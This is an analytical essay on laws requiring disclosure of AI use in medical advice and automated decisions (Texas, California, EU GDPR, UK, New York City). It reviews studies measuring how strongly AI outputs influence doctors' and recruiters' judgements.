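SB 1188 comes closest to a duty to disclose AI in medical advice. The duty depends on the purpose for which the doctor uses AI, so she can't avoid it by arguing that the output made little difference. Its main weakness is vagueness. The chapter does not define artificial intelligence, so it is unclear whether a doctor has to mention an automatic electrocardiogram reader. It also doesn't specify the form of disclosure. The law firm Hendershot Cowart advises in *New Texas Laws Require AI Disclosure in Healthcare* that doctors can tell patients orally or in writing, as long as they make clear that they use AI in care. SB 1188 directs state agencies to adopt rules where necessary, but the Texas Medical Board's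 *Rule Changes Effective September 3, 2026* (2026) covered matters such as continuing education and contained nothing on AI disclosure.

Under SB 1188, a doctor can face a penalty of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and up to $25,000 for a knowing one. A regulator can also suspend or revoke her licence after three violations.

HB 149's wording seems broader, since "in relation to" could cover almost any software in a hospital, but for health care it reuses the notice that government agencies must give to people who use their chatbots. That notice tells a person that he "is interacting with an artificial intelligence system", which makes sense for a patient typing symptoms into a chatbot but would be false for one who spoke only to his doctor while she consulted software.

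Professional bodies in Texas have described the duty differently. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* presents HB 149 as applying to care in which the patient interacts directly with an AI system. The Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use* describes SB 1188 and HB 149 together more broadly, as requiring doctors to disclose "the use of artificial intelligence when caring for patients". The narrower reading better fits the wording of the notice, but the wording on when notice is required better supports the wider one. A cautious doctor will probably tell every patient, which HB 149 lets her do through a link to a web page if the notice is conspicuous and in plain language.

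The attorney general must give a doctor 60 days' notice before suing her for violating HB 149, and can't sue if she fixes the problem and documents the fix within that time. If she doesn't, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one.

These laws may eventually change the professional standard too. *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, from the malpractice insurer TMLT, lists disclosure to patients among the conditions for using AI in diagnosis. If most Texas doctors follow that advice, an expert witness will be able to testify that disclosure is common practice.

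California's AB 3030 has a much narrower trigger. It applies only when generative AI, the kind that produces new text, images or sound, creates a message about the patient's health. According to an analysis on LexBlog, this definition excludes systems that make a prediction or recommendation from existing data. The law also doesn't cover appointment reminders or bills. Covered messages must also explain how to reach a human.

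Much of the software that influences treatment is of that kind. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024) gives an example when explaining why AI in medicine can be dangerous. In 2007, researchers developed an algorithm to help doctors judge whether someone who had had a caesarean could safely give birth vaginally. It gave Black and Latino patients a lower chance of success than white patients, and the committee says doctors performed more caesareans on them as a result. AB 3030 would not require a doctor to mention the algorithm, because it wrote no messages.

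### Messages that a clinician has read

Legislators added AB 3030's exemption for reviewed messages in June 2024. In April, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's draft had required a notice on these messages too, telling the patient both that AI had generated the text and that a person had reviewed it. The committee wanted patients to treat AI-generated instructions with "an appropriate degree of skepticism" and to know when they were communicating with a trusted provider. In August, the state's hospital and medical associations declared themselves neutral on the amended bill. In their joint letter, *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (Farouk and Soares, 2024), they acknowledged that patients want to know whether messages "really came from those providers or were generated by AI". A reviewed draft is hard to place in either category, since the AI wrote it and the doctor chose to send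 it.

The exemption makes sense if the purpose of the notice is to protect patients from mistakes. Generative AI sometimes invents facts, and a clinician who reads a draft carefully can remove them before the patient acts on them. She also takes responsibility for what she sends, much as she would for a letter drafted by an assistant. The exemption also gives hospitals that don't want to label their messages a reason to make sure somebody reads each one.

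But AB 3030 doesn't specify how careful the review must be, and the reviewer can be any licensed or certified provider, not necessarily the patient's own doctor. A busy doctor may read and approve forty drafts in an evening, and some of the experts in *That Message From Your Doctor?* worried that doctors would not be vigilant enough to catch dangerous errors.

Careful review doesn't remove the AI's influence either. Suppose a patient writes that he has felt dizzy since starting a new drug, and the AI drafts a reply suggesting he wait a week. His doctor reads the draft, finds nothing wrong and sends it, although she would have ordered a blood test if she had written the reply herself. The advice is acceptable and she stands behind it, but it came from the AI. The exemption treats checking the message for mistakes as if it also settled whether the patient should know that, which is a separate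 question.

UC San Diego puts its notice on messages that AB 3030 exempts. Under Texas's SB 1188, a doctor who uses AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates, and she must still tell her patients that she uses it.

### The prostate patient under each rule

Cohen's prostate patient would struggle to prove his claim under the professional standard. He would need evidence that reasonable physicians tell patients when software has recommended surgery, and his physician could reply that few of her colleagues do. A policy of telling patients at her own hospital would help him, but one hospital's policy doesn't establish what the profession considers reasonable.

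In Texas, SB 1188 describes his case almost exactly, because the system used his health record to recommend a course of treatment. His physician would have to disclose her use of AI even if she had overruled the system, since she would still have used it. But the duty is to disclose "the practitioner's use of that technology", and she could arguably meet it by telling all her patients that she uses AI in diagnosis and treatment. He would then know that she uses such systems, but not that one had recommended his operation, or had recommended surveillance if she overruled it.

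On the Texas Medical Association's reading, HB 149 would add no duty to notify him, because he never interacted with the system. On the wider reading he would get a notice, but perhaps too late, because it is due by the date the service or treatment first takes place. If that means the consultation, he would learn about the AI before choosing, but if it means the operation, a link sent on the morning of surgery might satisfy the law.

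In California, AB 3030 would not require his physician to tell him anything, because the system made its recommendation to her and she spoke to him herself. Even if she had used generative AI to write him a letter recommending the operation, she could leave out the notice once she had read and reviewed the letter. AB 1979, which Newsom signed on the day he vetoed AB 2575, requires hospitals and practices to take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians can exercise independent judgement when software informs their care, according to CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). His physician would have some protection if she wanted to disagree with the system, but he would have no right to be told that she had consulted it. He would have to bring an ordinary informed-consent claim and prove injury and causation.

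The Texas patient can't sue under HB 149, and SB 1188 provides for enforcement only by the attorney general and regulators. They can penalise his physician for not telling him about the AI, even if the operation went perfectly and he would have chosen it anyway.

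## What it means for an AI output to influence a decision

Texas's SB 1188 requires a physician to tell patients that she uses AI for diagnosis, whether or not it changed anything. Cohen's concern about AI with an outsized role depends on how much the AI influenced the physician, and the requirements of several newer statutes on automated decisions likewise depend on how much it influenced the decision. A court or hospital applying such a test has to know what counts as influence and how to detect it.

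### Four kinds of influence

Suppose the prostate patient's physician recommends surgery after seeing that the AI system favours it. Without the output, she might have recommended surveillance, in which case the output changed the outcome. Or she might have recommended surgery anyway, and the output changed only her belief, from fairly sure to very sure.

The output may also have been one of several sufficient reasons, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose the biopsy result and the output were each enough to persuade her, and she relied on both. She would still have recommended surgery if she had had only one of them. By the first test, neither made a difference, yet it would be odd to conclude that she had no reason for her advice.

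Finally, the output may have helped determine which options or evidence she considered, even though she weighed them and made the choice herself. The software might have listed surgery and surveillance but left out radiotherapy, or summarised the patient's record so that she read some test results and not others.

These notions can disagree about the same case. Consider three examples:

- A doctor settles on surgery, then opens the program and finds that it agrees with her.
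- An employer's software screens out an applicant before the recruiter sees her application.
- An AI summary of a patient's record omits the fact that he takes a blood thinner, and his surgeon reads only the summary.

| | Independent agreement | Filter that hides a candidate | Summary that omits a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the outcome | No | Only if the recruiter would have picked her | Only if the surgeon would have advised something else |
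| Changed a belief | Perhaps, by making the doctor surer | No, because the recruiter never forms a belief about her | Yes, if the fact would have altered the surgeon's view of the risk |
| One of several sufficient reasons | Only if the doctor comes to rely on it as well | Only loosely: the recruiter might have rejected her too, but never got the chance | No, because the surgeon doesn't know anything is missing |
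| Set the options or evidence | No | Yes | Yes |

A rule that counted only changed outcomes would often miss the filter and the summary, because it is hard to prove what the recruiter or surgeon would otherwise have done. Counting every use of AI would include the doctor who had already made up her mind. Di Palma and colleagues propose that an output is material when it serves as a reason for a clinical choice. This test covers overdetermined decisions well but fits the blood thinner case poorly, since the surgeon can't base her choice on a fact she has never seen.

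### Measuring how far a belief moved

Psychologists who study advice often ask people for a numerical estimate, show them someone else's, and then let them revise their own. In 1997 Harvey and Fischer introduced a simple measure of the result, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

The weight is 0 if the person ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it completely. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of a serious illness at 20%, then sees an AI estimate of 40% and revises hers to 35%. She has moved 15 of the 20 points between her first estimate and the AI's, so the weight is 0.75.

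Whether her decision changes depends on the risk at which she would start treatment. If her threshold is 30%, the output changes her decision from not treating the patient to treating him. If it is 45%, she still won't treat him, and wouldn't even if she adopted the AI's estimate outright. A small weight can also change a decision when a larger one does not. A doctor who moves from 29% to 31% after seeing an estimate of 49% gives the AI a weight of only 0.1, but she crosses the 30% threshold.

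Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found in *Stuck on Suggestions* that AI can shift people's beliefs substantially while changing few of their decisions. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI prediction on the screen. On average, the experts gave the AI's prediction about as much weight as their own first estimate (a version of the weight of advice averaged 0.51). But a common kind of DNA test needs a sample with about 25% tumour cells, and the experts' estimates moved across that threshold to match the AI's in only 67 of 560 assessments. Of those changes, 38 were mistakes and 29 were corrections, although the AI made the estimates more accurate overall.

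The figure of 0.51 is probably somewhat too high. Everyone used AI when they repeated the task two weeks later, and some experts would have changed their answers even without it. The averaged version of the measure also ignores direction, so a move away from the AI's prediction still counts as some reliance on it. A regression that accounted for direction gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.44, compared with 0.55 for the expert's first estimate.

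A weight near 0.5 can be sensible, because someone with no reason to think herself better or worse than an independent adviser would reasonably give both estimates equal weight. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and another study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate.

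The formula also divides by zero when the AI's estimate equals the doctor's initial one, so it gives no answer for independent agreement. Two researchers could also report different average weights from the same data, depending on how they calculate the average. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that pooling all the rounds of an experiment gives more influence to those in which the advice was far from the first estimate, whereas averaging by participant does not.

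When people choose between fixed options, researchers can measure an AI's influence with what *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people change their first answer to match the AI's. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had people decide whether an array of faces looked more happy or more sad. People switched their first answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with it and 0.3% of the time when the AI agreed. They switched about 4% of the time when they saw nobody else's answer, which is a useful baseline because people sometimes change their minds without any advice.

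None of these measures works well for someone who had no view to begin with. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes research in which the share of people willing to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3% when AI advice was available. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. In one of the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), financial stakes raised the share who withheld judgement despite having AI advice from 1% to only 7%. An adviser who gives a firm answer when she would otherwise have said "I'm not sure, let's get another test" has changed her advice considerably, but she has no initial number to put into the formula.

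### Measuring whether the AI made the difference

To learn whether an AI output changed a doctor's recommendation, we need to compare what she recommended with what she would have recommended without it. Nobody can observe both for the same patient. An experiment can compare groups of patients, but this shows less about each patient than it seems to.

Suppose doctors working without AI recommend surgery to 50 of 100 patients, and doctors using AI recommend it to 70 of 100 similar patients. For a patient in the second group whose doctor advised surgery, the probability that the AI made the difference is at least 20 out of 70, or 29%.

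Every patient belongs to one of four types, depending on what their doctor would advise with and without AI. The experiment gives only the two totals, and many combinations of types would produce them. The table shows the two extremes.

| Type of patient | If the AI made the least difference | If the AI made the most difference |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery with or without AI | 50 | 20 |
| Surgery only with AI | 20 | 50 |
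| Surgery only without AI | 0 | 30 |
| Surveillance with or without AI | 30 | 0 |

In both columns, doctors advise surgery to 70 patients with AI and to 50 without it. To see why no combination can go further, let *b* be the number of patients whose doctors advise surgery only with AI, and *c* the number whose doctors advise it only without AI. Patients who get the same advice either way don't affect the difference between the totals, so *b* − *c* = 20. Since *c* can't be negative, *b* is at least 20. It is at most 50, because these patients are all among the 50 whose doctors would advise against surgery without AI. So *b* is between 20/70 and 50/70, or 29% to 71%, of the patients whose doctors advised surgery with AI.

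In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) call this chance the probability of necessity and prove general bounds on it. If *p* is the rate of surgery recommendations with AI and *q* is the rate without it, the probability is at least (*p* − *q*)/*p*, or zero if that is negative, and at most (1 − *q*)/*p*, or one if that is greater than one.

The range assumes that the two groups are alike in everything that affects the recommendation except the AI. If doctors mostly opened the program for patients with larger tumours, some of the extra operations would be due to the tumours. Randomly assigning patients to the two groups removes this problem. The calculation also assumes that 50% and 70% are the true rates, but an experiment with 100 patients in each group would leave some doubt about both.

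We can replace the range with a single figure of 29% if we also assume that the AI never turns anyone away from surgery, so that *c* is zero. Tian and Pearl call this monotonicity. The assumption might hold for a program that can only raise an alarm, but it is doubtful for a system that sometimes recommends surveillance, as the one in Cohen's variant did.

If doctors recommended surgery for 50 of 100 patients both with and without AI, the share of patients whose advice the AI changed could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The AI might have changed nothing, or it might have moved 50 patients into surgery and the other 50 out of it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of an AI chatbot that helped prepare patients' visits to specialists, and found no detectable systematic change in the physicians' notes or decisions. Because the result comes from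 real consultations, it is a useful counterweight to laboratory studies. But it concerns overall patterns, so, as in the surgery example, some patients may still have received different advice because of the chatbot.

Tian and Pearl note that American courts often hold a defendant responsible for an illness if exposure more than doubled its risk, because the exposure then more probably than not caused any given case. By the same reasoning, a patient could show that AI probably changed his recommendation if doctors advised surgery more than twice as often with AI as without it, say to 70 patients instead of 30. In the example above, they advised it only 1.4 times as often. The probability that AI changed his recommendation could be anywhere from 29% to 71%, so the patient could not prove that it probably did, and the hospital could not prove that it probably didn't.

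The same totals also give a range for how persuasive the AI was. Of the 50 patients whose doctors would have advised surveillance without the AI, between 20 and all 50 would have been told to have surgery with it. Tian and Pearl call this chance, here between 40% and 100%, the probability of sufficiency. It matters for overdetermination because an output can be strong enough to persuade a doctor who has no other reason to advise surgery, yet change nothing for a patient whose doctor was already persuaded by the biopsy.

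Researchers can narrow these ranges by combining an experiment with records of what doctors ordinarily do. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) instead uses partial knowledge of what causes what. But even a narrow range describes patients like this one as a group, so it can't identify which of them would have received different advice.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared the diagnoses doctors made with and without seeing an AI assistant's suggestions. Thirteen family doctors handled 260 difficult consultations with simulated patients. The assistant produced diagnoses in all of them, but the doctors could see its suggestions only in some. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor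 could see it, and 38.8% of the time if not. Most of the agreement with wrong suggestions would apparently have happened anyway, presumably because difficult cases lead doctors and software to the same mistakes.

If we take those percentages as exact, the formula implies that the AI made the difference in at least 30% of the cases where a doctor saw the wrong suggestion and gave the same diagnosis. But the gap between the two percentages was not statistically significant, so the true minimum could be zero. The assistant also helped doctors include the right diagnosis among their top three more often, about 75% of the time compared with 62% without it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

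A hospital would greatly overestimate an AI's influence if it looked only at how often its doctors agreed with the AI. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) developed measures of influence that go beyond agreement and applied them to four medical studies covering 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions.

### When the AI chooses what people see

For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. Most felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions. One described her screening tool as "basically like a filter" and said she did not need to double-check whom it removed. Another said she could "almost blindly" move forward the 15% of applicants that an AI agent had approved, and still felt in control because she was the one responsible.

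AI also influenced hiring beyond screening, because recruiters had it write job descriptions, interview questions and the rubrics they used to score candidates. Several used it to summarise interviews, and one pasted the summaries into candidates' files for the hiring manager. He said people very rarely went back to the full transcripts. A manager who read such a file might honestly say she had chosen the candidate without AI.

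The interviews don't show how many candidates would have got a job if the recruiters had worked without AI. The weight of advice can't show this either, since a recruiter has no initial opinion of an applicant she never sees. An employer could estimate the software's effect on who gets an interview by giving recruiters a random sample of the applications it rejected, mixed in with others, without telling them which were which. If the recruiters wanted to interview a tenth of the rejected applicants in the sample, then about a tenth of all the applicants the software rejects would have got an interview without it.

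The other nine-tenths are harder to classify. The filter didn't change their result, but it meant that no person considered them. An applicant who cares only about getting the job has lost nothing, but one who thinks an employer owes her a human reading has a complaint, even if a recruiter would have rejected her in ten seconds.

Summaries can change decisions without recommending anything. UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers chose summaries that drastically changed a review's tone, for example from negative to positive, so the experiment shows how much a distorted summary can matter but not how often AI produces one.

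The surgeon who read a summary without the blood thinner is in a similar position to those shoppers. She could check every line and find no mistake, because the mistake is an omission. To find it, she would have to read the full record, which the summary was supposed to spare her. The same applies to a list of treatments. Under *McCulloch*, doctors use their professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable. If a doctor starts from a list that software drew up, the software has made part of that decision.

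### How strongly wrong advice affects experts

Two tendencies can make people rely on AI more than they should. Anchoring keeps their estimates too close to a figure they have already seen, even an irrelevant one. Automation bias leads them to accept an automated recommendation without checking it properly.

In an experiment on automation bias in medicine by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. There was no real AI system, and the researchers chose how often the suggestions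 would be wrong, so we shouldn't expect the same drop in accuracy in an ordinary clinic.

Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered suggestions.

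Both experiments compare good advice with bad advice. They don't show what the doctors would have done without advice, so each gap may combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered the share by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade also changed people's choices, but significantly less. In hiring, *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose equally across groups without AI, but chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time.

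These effects are much larger than the one in the pathology experiment, where wrong AI predictions overturned correct judgements in about 7% of assessments. But the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. A pathologist can move halfway towards a prediction and often still reach the same judgement, while an investor choosing between two funds has to pick one. It would be a mistake to base a rule for all decisions on the amount of influence typical of one kind.

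### Whether people can tell how far AI moved them

Much of the evidence suggests that an adviser may not know whether AI influenced her. Asking her is the simplest way to find out, but her answer may be wrong.

In another of their experiments, Glickman and Sharot had 120 people estimate what share of a group of dots was moving from left to right. Each person worked with an accurate algorithm, one that consistently overestimated, and one that was accurate on average but erratic. The accurate algorithm improved people's estimates by about as much as the biased one distorted them, but people reported that the accurate one had influenced them more. Perhaps they noticed the advice they found helpful and took the rest for their own judgement. If doctors do the same, they will be less likely to report AI's influence when it has misled them than when it has helped them.

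Experience may make people more confident in denying that something influenced them. In an anchoring study that The Transmitter describes, researchers showed estate agents and students property details with altered listing prices. The prices affected the agents as much as the students. The students admitted the influence, but the agents largely insisted that they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

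People may also not notice AI's influence when nobody has given them advice. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, some of whom wrote about social issues with an AI tool that suggested how to finish their sentences and favoured one side. The opinions these people later expressed moved towards that side, and most of them were unaware of the bias or its effect. A doctor who uses AI to draft her notes might be influenced in the same way, though the experiments did not test this.

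A more recent experiment gives some reason to trust self-reports. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three drug company stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had chosen in advance. In half of the conversations, it used the same evidence but tailored its arguments to the person's circumstances and values. This raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. People who heard the tailored arguments also reported feeling more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy.

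So people can sometimes sense that AI has influenced them. But a group can feel more influenced on average even if its individual members can't say correctly whether they would have chosen differently without AI. A physician who tells her patient that the AI made no difference may sincerely believe it and be wrong. A rule that required disclosure only when advisers believed AI had influenced them would depend on the judgement that these experiments give most reason to doubt.

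### Recording a judgement before seeing the output

One remedy is for the adviser to write down her own view before she looks at the AI's. This provides the initial estimate needed to calculate the weight of advice. It also helps identify independent agreement, because a physician who had already recorded "surgery" can show that she didn't get the idea from the program. Two years later, her note would be better evidence than her memory of the consultation.

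Looking at the case first may also reduce anchoring. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated a quantity after reading some background and seeing an anchor, a number that could distort their answer. On average, their estimates lay about 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when they saw the anchor first, and 68% when they read the background first, so the anchor had less effect when it came second. The experiment did not test whether writing down a first estimate helps further.

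Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested the practice with 70 American physicians. Some used AI from the start of each written case. Others answered first with ordinary resources such as UpToDate, then read the AI's analysis and revised their answers. Overall scores were similar, at 85% for AI first and 82% for answering first, and both were better than the 75% physicians scored before seeing the AI. But those who answered first did 8.9% worse on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient. They also took about a minute longer per case, although that difference was not statistically significant.

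People who answer a question before seeing the AI's answer may become attached to their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 27 people in which those who were more confident in a first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, even after allowing for which answer was right. This reluctance protects people from bad advice but also keeps them from accepting good advice. A hospital with a very accurate system might reasonably prefer better diagnoses to a clear record of the AI's influence.

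The record can be misleading. Everett and colleagues noticed that when physicians pasted their answers into the AI system, its supposedly independent analysis sometimes seemed to follow theirs. Agreement between them is then weak evidence that either is right. A hospital could avoid this by storing the physician's first answer where the AI cannot access it.

Repeated use of an AI can also influence the judgments people make before they see its output. In the experiment with faces, Glickman and Sharot always had people answer before they saw the AI's response. The AI called too many of the arrays sad, and over 300 rounds people's first answers shifted in the same direction. They judged 49.9% of arrays to be more sad before working with the AI, and 61.4% by the last block of rounds. Similarly, a physician who has used the same system for a year might write down a first judgment that the system's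 earlier outputs had already influenced. Her record would then make it look as if she and the AI had agreed independently.

Recording a judgement first helps least when the AI filters or summarises information. If the surgeon writes down her view after reading the AI's summary, the omission of the blood thinner has already affected that view. She would need to read the full record first, and might then have little use for the summary. The recruiter can't write down a view of an applicant whose application never reaches her.

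## Laws that ask whether a human still decides

How much an AI output influenced someone is hard to measure, so several laws use a simpler test of whether a person or software made the decision. If a person made it, these laws generally don't require anyone to mention the software. They mostly protect affected persons, such as job applicants and borrowers. The duty to tell them usually falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in making its decisions.

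Suppose 200 people apply for a job and software ranks them. A recruiter sees that one applicant came 180th, reads his CV for 40 seconds and rejects him. She could have invited him to an interview, so in one sense the decision was hers, but she may have opened the CV expecting to agree with the software. The law where he applied determines whether anyone must tell him about the ranking.

### The European Union: "solely" automated decisions

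Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In practice, this bans such decisions unless the organisation needs to make one for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

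An organisation that makes these decisions must tell people so when it collects their data, give them meaningful information about the logic involved and explain the possible consequences. People can ask for the same information later. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, they can also give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

If "solely" is read literally, the rejected applicant gets none of this. The regulation's preamble gives the example of online recruiting "without any human intervention", and the recruiter did intervene, though only for 40 seconds. On that reading, an employer could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click through the software's rejections.

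The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with part of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It disclosed her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, calling them trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

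If the court had accepted this, she might not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had made no decision, and the lender generally wouldn't have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The court avoided this by treating the score itself as the decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Since SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, a bank could not escape the rule by having an employee sign the refusal.

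Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling treated the score as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. The same score might not count as a decision if lenders gave it little weight.

To apply *SCHUFA* to the recruiter, a court would need to know how the employer's recruiters use the ranking across many CVs, not just what she did with one. The ranking probably plays what the Court of Justice called a "determining role" if they reject almost everyone in the bottom half, however long they spend on each CV, and probably doesn't if they regularly interview people from that half. This test is practical, but it can mislead because recruiters and software may reject the same people simply because those people are plainly unqualified.

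The *SCHUFA* ruling fits best when an outside company produces the ranking, because the court was worried about cases in which one organisation calculates a score and another uses it. An employer that runs its own software has less excuse for not knowing how it works, and in that case a court might go back to asking whether 40 seconds of reading was enough to stop the rejection being "solely" automated. The ruling doesn't settle that question.

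### The United Kingdom: meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules have applied in full since February 5, 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate people's personal characteristics, such as ranking job applicants by how well they are likely to perform at work.

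The Act does not define "meaningful", though it lets ministers make regulations about which cases qualify. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, says that human review must be more than a token gesture, and should be timely and competent. In March 2026, the data protection regulator opened a consultation on new guidance.

Another part of the same Act sets a different test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The recruiter had that opportunity, so her decision would count as human there. "Meaningful" in the ordinary test must require more than an opportunity, or Parliament would have had no reason to write two tests.

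The time the recruiter spent on a CV doesn't alone show whether she made the decision. If the job requires a driving licence and the applicant says he doesn't have one, she can properly reject him in seconds. But if he looks like a plausible candidate and she can give no reason for rejecting him except his rank, her involvement was probably token.

If it was, the employer must give him information about the decision and let him comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The Act does not say when he must receive the information, although ministers can make rules about that too.

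Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the reform as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For most other decisions, an employer may now reject someone automatically, and the threshold determines only whether that person is entitled to be told and to ask for a human to review the decision.

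### California: a three-part test for the reviewer

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) take effect on January 1, 2027. They cover technology that processes personal information and replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Significant decisions include those about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. Smaller businesses are mostly exempt.

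The regulations define human involvement more precisely than British law does. The reviewer must:

1. know how to interpret and use the output;
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

According to the law firm Kegler Brown, a business has made the decision without human involvement unless it meets all of these conditions.

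The recruiter could fail on each condition. She may not know what a rank of 180th means, since the person ranked 180th may be almost as good as the one ranked 20th if the software gave most applicants nearly identical scores. If she only glanced at the ranking, she probably did not analyse it, and 40 seconds may not be long enough to analyse the CV. If her manager has told her not to interview anyone ranked below 100th, she lacks the authority to change the result. National Law Review expects that, because of this third condition, reviewing outputs will probably fall to fairly senior people.

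If the employer's process fails the test, it must give applicants a notice no later than when it collects the information that the software will process. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the notice must describe:

- the kinds of personal information that affect the output;
- how the business uses the output, and whether it is the only factor;
- what role a human plays;
- how the business would decide about someone who opted out.

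Afterwards, the applicant can ask how the software processed his information, what output it produced about him and how the employer used it.

This notice is the most informative of the four because it would tell the applicant roughly how much the ranking counted. But an employer doesn't have to send it if its recruiters pass the three-part test, so the duty to describe the human's role applies only to businesses in which humans have little or no role.

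California also requires businesses to let people opt out of ADMT or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. But an employer need not offer either option if it uses the software only to assess how well applicants could do the job, and the software does so without unlawful discrimination. So the applicant might be able to find out that he ranked 180th but have no right under these regulations to have anyone reconsider him.

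### New York City: how much weight the output gets

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that issues a score, classification or recommendation that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. "Assist" sounds much broader than "replace", and most recruiters would probably say that a ranking of 200 applicants substantially assists them.

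The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed it considerably. Under the rule it adopted in April 2023, DCWP (2023), an employer comes within the law only if it does one of three things:

- relies solely on the output;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including a human's judgement.

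The third condition was slightly broader in an earlier draft, where it also covered using an output to "modify" a conclusion. The digital rights group CDT (2022) objected that even that draft was narrower than the law. A ranking that changed a recruiter's "probably" to "probably not" fits "modify" better than "overrule".

The second condition can exempt an employer that relies more heavily on a ranking than one it covers. Suppose one employer bases 40% of its decision on a ranking and 60% on an interview, while another bases 20% on a ranking and 10% on each of eight other criteria. Only the second employer is covered, because its ranking outweighs each of the other criteria. An employer that based its decision entirely on two equally weighted programs could argue that it was exempt because neither outweighed the other. The civil liberties group NYCLU (2023) complained that the weighting condition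 went beyond the law's intent and would leave many tools out.

Most recruiters don't assign percentages. The employer in the example could say that the CV mattered more than the ranking, and the applicant couldn't check. Even the recruiter might not know which mattered more. If she judged the CV after seeing that he came 180th, the ranking may have affected her opinion of it and so counted for more than any official weighting would show. The law would clearly apply if she had liked the CV but rejected him because of his rank, since the ranking would have overruled her judgment.

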